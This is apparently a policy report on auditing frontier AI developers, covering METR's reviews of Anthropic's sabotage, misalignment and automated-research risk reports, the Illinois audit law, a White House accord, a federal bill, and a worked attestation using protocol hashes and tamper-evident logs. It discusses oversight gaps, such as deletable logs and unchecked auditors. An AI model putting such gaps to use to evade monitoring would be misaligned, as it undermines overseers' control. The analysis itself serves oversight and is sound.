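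The most critical review followed in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this. METR faulted part of that evidence, a survey of how staff used the model, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no," and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

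METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. An auditor also needs to judge a developer's evidence separately from its conclusion, because the conclusion can be true even when the evidence for it is bad.

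METR published two versions of this review as well and recommended the original, which describes Anthropic's report as METR first received it. Readers who saw only the updated version might not realise how much Anthropic had revised its report in response to the review.

Readers could not see Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration or the full survey. METR had seen some of this through other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

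METR had much less material for a review it published on October 20, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. The veto still matters to readers, because if Anthropic had ever blocked a review, outsiders might not know that it existed.

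METR's review of the August report's section on automated research appeared on November 5 and questioned the "factor of 2." For this review, METR had a large amount of other internal data besides the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" how fast Anthropic was accelerating, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

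### The acceleration assessment

On the same day, METR published its assessment of whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

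The work totals roughly 1,100 hours, far less than the 8,000 hours of control testing that one audit committee member described to GAO, though the two jobs are too different to compare closely.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Reasonable alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

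METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Some of its other evidence was very loose. According to Brinsa, staff in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR didn't treat this as a measure of how fast the models were improving.

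Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR neither sought nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's benchmark scores for them. An error in how Anthropic ran the benchmarks could therefore have made METR's estimate wrong.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a veto, and it resembles an accountant's duty to disclose limits on an audit. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently, and readers cannot tell whether one would have. Letting a second organisation see the same evidence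 and publish its own conclusion would help more than a longer description of the gaps.

Not all of METR's reviews are redacted this heavily. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The subject probably explains the difference, because a rival could learn more from how Anthropic speeds up its research than from how it supervises its agents.

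The terms were changing while METR worked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access." The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that the team's six members could use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The company also provided hardware and a place to work.

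### Where the reviews fall on the scale

The levels describe whole audits, so placing METR's narrower reviews on them takes some judgment.

| METR's work at Anthropic | Nearest level | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | AAL-1 | Expert opinion |
| Sabotage report, March 2026 | AAL-1 | Expert opinion |
| Automated research, May 2026 | AAL-1 | Expert opinion, with one check of a count |
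| High-stakes misalignment, October 2026 | Below AAL-1 | Expert opinion |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Expert opinion, with a check of a public claim against private records |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Evaluation |

The acceleration assessment is similar to an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of internal records and interviews. But an AAL-2 auditor also reproduces some of the company's evaluations and confirms that the models it examined are the ones in use. METR could do neither because it did not run the models. The assessment is an evaluation because METR did the measuring, although it measured a company's rate of progress rather than the abilities of a single model.

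None of the six reviews is an attestation, mainly because they lacked criteria rather than access. Anthropic claimed that a risk was "very low," but no written standard defines "very low" or the evidence needed to establish it. METR could assess whether the information was adequate and the argument rigorous, as a peer reviewer might, but it could not report that the claim met a standard.

By contrast, an auditor could check the miscounted survey answer by repeating the count from the original responses, using a written rule for handling blanks, and then report whether Anthropic's summary was correct. Two competent people should get the same answer without needing a theory of AI risk. METR's reviews therefore already include some attestation, mixed with much harder judgments.

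METR has also relied on statements it could not check. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist." METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading. Financial auditors also collect written statements from management, but they may not base a conclusion on those statements alone. The checklist would be a good starting point for an attestation if someone checked each answer against the records.

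### Employees who talk to outsiders

METR's work also covers other developers, and in October 2026 it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. That month OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation found they had violated its policies on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

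The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

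Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's findings and the messages in question. A developer has to stop employees from sharing secrets without permission, even with well-meaning evaluators. But whatever happened, other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, by one account, involved contact with an evaluator. Some will be more careful in their next interview with an auditor, who may not notice what they leave out.

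An auditor can partly prevent this with a contract that states which employees may speak to it, what they may discuss and through which channels, so that nobody has to guess whether an answer is allowed. Managers should not be in the room during interviews. The developer could also agree to tell the auditor before disciplining anyone for contact with it, so that the auditor could ask whether it had lost a source of evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition against retaliation is meant to protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, but the employees who answer their questions have more to lose.

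If staff won't speak freely, the auditor has to rely more on logs and other records. That would be a bigger problem for judging whether managers would really have delayed a launch than for confirming the date of a test. If the developer restricts an essential interview, the auditor should disclose the restriction and, in a serious case, decline to give a conclusion.

### Whether developers act on the findings

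A careful outside review can still have little effect on the developer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations since March 2023. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. They classed 179 findings as significant risks, then looked for the company's response.

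For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% may include problems that developers fixed. A company would count as having no response if it fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. For example, SecureBio reported that OpenAI supplied a safer variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after its tests. Under the researchers' definition, that would count as a response only if OpenAI itself had published the change and linked it to SecureBio's finding. If there were any such uncounted fixes, the true share of unaddressed findings is lower than 86%, but nobody outside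 the companies can calculate it.

Reporting rules could reduce that uncertainty. They could require AI developers to answer evaluators' findings in writing, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act, and to state within, say, 60 days whether they had fixed each problem, planned to fix it or disagreed. A later audit could then test the claimed fixes. METR has published something similar at least once. In October 2025, it listed its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for the gpt-oss models along with OpenAI's follow-up.

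### Too few experts, leaks, speed and false comfort

Few people can judge whether a model might sabotage research, which limits the number of reviews like METR's. Attestation is less limited by this shortage, because tracing a model version or recounting survey answers requires patience and access more than rare expertise. If five developers each had three engagements a year as large as METR's acceleration assessment, the work would take about 16,500 hours, or eight or nine full-time people. Finding that many competent auditors seems possible, though full AAL-2 audits would need more. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, so evaluators are already not limited to specialist nonprofits.

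Leaks are a more serious worry. Homewood and colleagues list information security among the main drawbacks of compliance reviews, and an evaluator holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

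Auditors can lower this risk by leaving the evidence at the company. METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware and a place to work, so its members may not need to copy much to their own systems. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. Even with both measures, an auditor could remember a secret and repeat it later. Audit firms that hold the unpublished results of competing companies face the same risk, but they are bound by strict contracts and professional penalties that AI evaluators mostly lack so far.

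Outside reviews can also arrive too late. METR's review of the research section appeared almost four months after the August report's cut-off date. Anthropic publishes risk reports often enough that a review can come out at about the same time as the next report. METR's broad questions take time to answer, and more staff would speed up the work only to a point.

An auditor could complete an attestation faster by preparing before the release. It could examine the developer's evaluation procedure and record-keeping once or twice a year, then check only a few facts for each new model, such as the version tested, the dates and the reported scores. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix of periodic reviews, extra checks after major changes and automated monitoring. They also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, which would be useful for developers that update their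 models every few weeks.

Even a prompt and accurate review can mislead people who read only its conclusion. Someone who heard in May that METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 would not have guessed that METR considered the company's evidence inadequate. A developer can also advertise an outside review without mentioning that it lasted three weeks or that the reviewers never used the model. Banning such reviews would leave the public with only the developer's claims, so it would be better to control how people report them. Every published conclusion could include its assurance level and one sentence on what the auditor did not examine, and a developer that quoted the conclusion would have to quote that sentence too.

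## The Illinois audit law and the White House accord

METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic gave it access. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Six companies have also promised the White House that each will hire one by the end of 2026. Both arrangements are partly modeled on accounting, but neither assigns anyone to inspect the auditors.

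### Who the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The law requires audits only of "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It covers catastrophic risks, which are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from a model with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon,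 a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

From 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds. It can also change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. An auditor will therefore have to determine which version applied on the day of each evaluation, since a developer could otherwise excuse a skipped test by citing a later version.

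When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act impose similar duties, but the law firm Cooley notes that neither requires an audit.

### What the auditor has to conclude

The audit covers compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, model reports and audits. It does not cover the duty to report serious incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, although lawyers have summarised it as covering the whole Act.

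But Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about the developer's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Read literally, this requires the auditor to consider whether the developer's public claims about its safety evaluations were true. That comes close to attesting to a system card, although the law does not tell the auditor to list the claims and check each one.

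The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material." Suppose a framework requires biological tests before every release, and the developer tests five models on time and the sixth two weeks late. One auditor might find substantial compliance with one material deviation, and another might find that the developer failed to comply. Readers would learn about the late test either way. Under Section 404, by contrast, an auditor has a definition of material weakness to apply and must give an adverse opinion if it finds such a weakness.

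The law also doesn't specify whose interpretation prevails when a framework is unclear. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, and an Illinois auditor would have had to choose between their interpretations or avoid the question. Auditors of online platforms in the EU have mostly accepted their clients' definitions.

The auditor must also provide "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This is the closest the law comes to Section 404, but it doesn't require the auditor to test the controls in operation or conclude whether they are effective. A thorough auditor might try to bypass a safety filter to see whether anyone notices, but another could just describe the organisation chart in detail.

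The Act also does not specify whether the auditor should report on the controls as of one date or over the whole year. For safety evaluations, the report should cover the whole year, because a control that works in December may not have been working when a model was tested in May.

### Choosing an auditor and giving it access

The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the standards for auditing financial statements. Their separate attestation standards for examining whether a client complied with a law would fit better. Nobody has written standards specifically for auditing AI safety frameworks, so two auditors could follow different rules and both claim to comply with the Act. Unlike the EU's rules for auditing online platforms, the Act doesn't require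 reasonable assurance.

The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting or cybersecurity firm can therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, which seems sensible because much of the work is tracing records. But there is no licence or exam, and the developer decides whether the firm it wants is competent.

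The Act prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest." Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, although Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. The Act does not limit how long an auditor can keep a client, and it does not require a cooling-off period before the auditor's staff can join the developer. The auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest in the report, which may discourage the worst of them.

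The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions against leaks, but they could prevent the auditor from keeping working papers detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct the audit, which the PCAOB requires of financial auditors. The developer could instead store the papers on its premises in a sealed archive that only the auditor and a regulator can access.

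The Act also has no general rule requiring developers to keep evaluation records. A developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and anything it redacts from published documents for five years. But it could apparently delete evaluation logs before the auditor arrives, unless its own framework requires keeping them.

The Act only partly protects employees who speak to the auditor. Its whistleblower section covers safety staff who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain colleagues, but does not mention auditors. The Act also amends an existing state law to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, without specifying who must receive the disclosure. It would probably protect someone who tells the auditor that a test never took place, though it might not protect someone who frankly answers a question about a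 lawful but embarrassing decision.

### Publication and penalties

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The Act doesn't require the auditor to state whether any conclusion depends heavily on redacted material, something METR was able to disclose at Anthropic.

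State officials also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for the report, the developer must give them access, but apparently still with redactions. The Act exempts full versions from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain them sometimes. It would be better to give the state the full report by default.

The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the audit. A developer that hires one in December 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029.

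The state's emergency management agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts, or for not correcting false information in it. Only the Attorney General can sue over the more serious violations. A large developer that skips its audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level, the lowest that would check whether a developer followed its procedures, would cost $1 million or more. A developer could therefore pay less for skipping its first audit than for getting one at that level. Skipping it would do more damage to the developer's reputation, and perhaps to its chances of winning customers who need reassurance, than to its finances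 through the penalty.

The Act has no penalty for an auditor that does bad work, and no executive has to sign a statement that the developer complied.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the accord calls for:

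1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

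This structure resembles the one public companies use for financial reporting. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's AI task force, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House has since published deadlines that the companies agreed on with the task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a board committee meeting to review compliance.

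The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards it will presumably audit against. Accountants are not supposed to accept an attestation engagement without suitable criteria. Hiring the auditor early could still help if it pushes the company to write standards that an outsider can test. But an auditor that helps write them will later have to judge its own advice, so the board committee should approve the final text.

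The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also vague. An evaluator could measure how well a model answers virology questions without examining any internal controls. The accord calls for an assessment of the controls, so such a test alone shouldn't satisfy it, but nobody has the authority to tell a company that. Desai has pointed out that the accord doesn't define independence. The December deadlines didn't fix this, and they don't set a date by which the auditor must finish.

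The accord's commitments are voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the accord was morally binding, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments could perhaps face action under ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that quietly missed a deadline would probably face only embarrassment.

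The risk of embarrassment gives the companies some reason to keep their promises, since the promises are public and the companies compete for government business. The accord also applies a year before the Illinois audits and covers the whole country. If the companies use their first audits under the accord to prepare for the Illinois ones, they will learn which records are missing while the consequences are still mild.

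### Internal audit at AI companies

The accord's second layer is what other large companies call internal audit, in which employees check controls that their colleagues operate. This separation is important because a team that watches models for dangerous behaviour can't impartially judge its own monitoring.

The White House's list of deadlines, however, describes the team as one that will "monitor model safety," which is the first layer's job. A company could meet that deadline by renaming its existing safety team, and would then have nobody inside the company checking the controls.

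A real internal audit team could do things that are hard for an outsider. It could watch an evaluation as it runs, rescore some of the answers the same afternoon, test the company's safety filters every month, and examine material that the company would never show to outsiders. An external auditor could then use some of the team's results, as the PCAOB allows when internal auditors are competent and objective, and focus its own work on the riskiest claims.

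The team's members work for the company and may own its shares, which is an obvious weakness. In corporate finance, the usual remedy is to have the head of internal audit report to the board's audit committee, which also has a say over that person's pay and dismissal. The accord adopts part of this remedy by having the team report to an independent board committee. To be effective, the committee would need to meet regularly and speak to the team without executives in the room. So far, the companies have scheduled only one meeting.

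### Compared with Section 404

| | Section 404 | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim examined | Controls over financial reporting are effective | Developer substantially complied with Section 10 | Controls on frontier models work |
| Criteria | A recognised control framework, such as COSO's | The law and the developer's own framework | Each company's own standards, due in January 2027 |
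| Who signs | Chief executive, chief financial officer and audit firm | Lead auditor | Not specified |
| Standards for the auditor | Written by the PCAOB | "Generally accepted" standards, not named | None named |
| Who inspects the auditor | PCAOB | Nobody | Nobody |
| Liability | Criminal penalties for false certification; sanctions for auditors | Civil penalties for the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million | None under the accord |
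| Publication | Both management's and the auditor's reports | Summary and redacted report | Reports to a board committee |

The Illinois law copies the accounting model's annual outside audit, assessment of internal controls and ban on fees that depend on the result. The White House accord copies the model's internal audit team and board committee. A developer subject to both would have most of the people that the model requires.

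There would still be no signed statement from the developer's executives to give the auditor a specific claim to test. An executive who has to sign "we ran every test our framework requires" will usually check with staff first. Illinois could add this requirement at little expense.

The lack of an inspector is more serious. PCAOB inspectors often find serious deficiencies in financial audits, even though the profession is mature and auditors know that an inspector may read their working papers. An AI auditor in Illinois will have less experience and vaguer standards, and no inspector will check its work. If it signs a report without doing the work, the developer has little reason to complain and nobody else will see the evidence.

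Desai asks in Fortune who audits the AI auditors. In Illinois, the state could do so fairly simply. Because there are only a handful of developers to cover, a small team could re-check part of every audit every year, whereas the PCAOB has to select a sample of audits. The state could also fund this work, because the Act already makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. The legislature would have to give the state access to auditors' papers and the power to disqualify an auditor. Finding experts would be harder, and Illinois might do better to share them with other states.

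### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would provide some supervision of the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four other sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The bill would require frameworks, model cards, incident reports and independent audits, with more duties for larger developers.

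According to PolicyRisk, the "large" tier would cover companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending improves on the Illinois threshold. A lab that earns $100 million and spends $2 billion could easily have a dangerous model, and this bill would cover it while the Illinois law would not. Both would exempt a lab with no revenue.

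According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, very large developers would undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations." Licensing can give a regulator some control over who does the assessments. Letting the licensing authority read a verifier's working papers and repeat its tests would matter more than the entry requirements, because a well-qualified applicant can still do a careless audit.

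The verifiers would have a harder task than the Illinois auditors. They would have to judge whether a developer's framework adequately mitigates catastrophic risk, as well as whether the developer followed its procedure. If researchers can't agree on what is adequate, licensed verifiers won't be able to either. Verifiers should report the two conclusions separately, so that disagreement about the framework doesn't obscure a clear finding that the developer skipped a test.

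The campaign group Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could improve methods and lower prices, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose their own verifiers, as happened among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Licensing would help only if verifiers sometimes lost their licences.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made at the time and verification is truly independent. The point about records is right and applies equally to the Illinois law, because an auditor who arrives months after a test can't recreate a log that nobody kept.

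The bill would also override state laws on AI risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but states would keep their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. The override would probably remove the Illinois audit requirement. Developers that are "large" but not "very large" could be worse off if the federal audit is weaker.

Congress has made little progress on HB9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September no AI bill from that summer had reached the House floor. The same week, OpenAI endorsed HB9925's audit provision, its first support for a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

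### An industry body like FINRA

Another proposal is an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the private nonprofit self-regulator for US brokers. FINRA writes rules, examines brokers and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and the SEC supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could be the start of a similar body.

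An industry body could write technical standards much faster than a legislature and pay enough to hire people who understand the models. It could, for instance, fill the largest gap in the criteria by deciding how many attempts count as full elicitation.

FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single one can dominate it. An AI body with six members would depend on each of them for money and expertise, and unless the law made membership compulsory, any of them could threaten to leave. FINRA also oversees brokers, not the auditors who check them, so an AI body on the same model would supervise developers and would still need a separate power to inspect their auditors.

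The accounting profession's experience with self-regulation is discouraging. Before 2002, the profession largely policed itself through audit firms' reviews of one another's work. Congress created the PCAOB because it no longer trusted that arrangement after Enron. An industry body could reasonably write the technical standards for AI evaluations, subject to a public regulator's approval, but a body the industry doesn't control should inspect the audits.

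### The case against making audits compulsory

Opponents of a mandate can argue that it comes too early. There are no settled standards for evaluating frontier models, and Cooley notes that AI audits, unlike ordinary compliance audits, involve complex judgments about safety and catastrophic risk. An auditor who has to sign off every year will check what is easy to check, such as whether a policy exists. The first audits of online platforms had this problem. Once companies and auditors have built their routines around paperwork, those routines may be difficult to replace.

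Congress also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act before there was a standard for auditing controls under it, and the PCAOB wrote one because the law required it. That standard was so expensive to follow that the PCAOB replaced it after three years. A mandate can therefore lead to standards, but Congress had created a body to write and revise them, and the Illinois General Assembly did not assign that work to anyone. The argument about timing is therefore stronger against the Illinois law than against mandates in general.

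A related objection is that there are too few auditors, since no profession of AI auditors exists. Illinois gave the market almost 18 months to prepare, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one. There should be enough auditors if the first ones in Illinois concentrate on dates, model versions and missing runs.

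The patchwork of state laws worries companies and many members of Congress. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. In a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, presents uniform federal standards as the alternative to fifty sets of state rules. State requirements already differ, with California giving developers 15 days to report a serious incident and Illinois and New York giving them 72 hours. New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 people instead of 50.

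Audit rules are not yet a patchwork, though, because only Illinois requires audits. The Illinois law also lets the state accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, if the federal document requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord would almost certainly not qualify. Other states could copy this clause and also accept an Illinois audit, so that a developer needs only one. A single federal audit would still be simpler, and would be better if it were at least as demanding. If the federal government overrode the state laws without replacing their audit requirements, only voluntary promises would remain.

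OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Some critics suspect that large companies favour regulation because it burdens their rivals, but the cost argument is weak here. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company the law covers 0.2% of its revenue, and start-ups below the revenue threshold don't need one.

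Incumbents could also capture the audits in a different way, by choosing the auditors, writing the criteria and advertising the result. A developer might be willing to pay $1 million a year for a report that it "substantially complied" with a framework it wrote itself. Incumbents' support for a mandate may partly reflect how little it demands. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies even more strongly to the voluntary accord than to the Illinois law. Having someone other than the developers assign the auditors and inspect their work would address it.

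Compulsory audits might also lead companies to write less down. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an auditor's description of a missed test may give the Attorney General evidence for a case. A cautious developer could respond by promising fewer tests. The Attorney General could weaken that incentive by announcing, before 2028, that developers who find, disclose and fix their own mistakes will pay much smaller penalties than those who hide them.

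## A worked attestation of one evaluation claim, from protocol to opinion

This section works through an audit of the biological-risk claim from the start of the report: "Before release we ran our biological-risk evaluations on the final model with full elicitation, and it stayed below our threshold." The developer, the auditor and all the figures from their engagement are invented, but the research on secure hardware and cryptographic proofs is real.

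### The protocol

On March 2, the developer writes a protocol with these rules:

- The model gets five attempts at each of 1,200 biology tasks, which produces 6,000 transcripts.
- In every attempt it can search the web, run code and make up to 50 tool calls.
- It solves a task if at least one attempt succeeds. A refusal counts as a failed attempt.
- The threshold is 600 solved tasks, or 50%.
- If the developer changes the model's weights after testing, it must repeat the whole evaluation.

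The developer tests the model from March 9 to 13, decides on March 17 to release it, and releases it on March 24. Its system card reports 480 solved tasks, or 40%. The auditor arrives on April 6 to give reasonable assurance.

"Full elicitation" now means five attempts with these tools and limits. But the auditor also needs to know that the developer didn't write the rules after seeing the score. The developer can prove this by publishing a hash of the protocol on March 2. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The common SHA-256 formula produces 64 characters, however long the file is. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and a good formula makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same hash.

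Outsiders can't recover the tasks from the hash, so the developer can publish the hash without helping anyone make a weapon. In April, the auditor hashes the full protocol and checks that the result matches the hash published in March.

A dishonest developer could publish the hashes of ten protocols, some stricter than others, and later produce whichever one the model passed. The auditor should ask for the file behind every protocol hash the developer has published. This is easiest if the developer has to post the hashes in a numbered public list.

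### Controls, records and tests

The developer's launcher, the software that starts evaluations, splits the work into 60 runs of 20 tasks each. For each assertion, the table lists a control the developer should have, the record it leaves and the auditor's test.

| Assertion | Control | Record | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluation took place | Launcher registers each run before starting it | Register of runs; transcripts | Match every registered run to a computing job; read a sample of transcripts |
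| It came before the decision to release | No release meeting until the results report is final | Time-stamped log; minutes | Compare the times of the last run, the report and the decision |
| The model tested was the model released | Release system compares the two models' hashes | Hash at test; hash at release | Compute both hashes from the files |
| Tools and effort matched the protocol | Launcher takes its settings from the protocol | Settings file for each run; tool calls in transcripts | Compare all 60 settings files with the protocol; re-run 120 tasks |
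| The scoring was correct | A second scorer checks a sample | Score sheets | Re-score 300 transcripts |
| The developer reported every relevant run | Weekly comparison of the register with the computing jobs | Signed comparison sheets | Repeat the comparison for the whole period |
| The result reached the people who decided | Approvers sign a memo that states the result | Signed memo; minutes | Match the memo to the results; interview each approver alone |

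### Logs that are hard to rewrite

The auditor arrives more than three weeks after the tests, so it needs some assurance that nobody has edited the records since. An append-only log can provide it. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

If someone changes an entry from March 10, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Correcting the stored hash causes the same mismatch in the following entry, and so on to the end of the log. An administrator could still recompute all the later hashes, so every night the developer sends the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service. After that, nobody can alter the day's entries without the auditor noticing.

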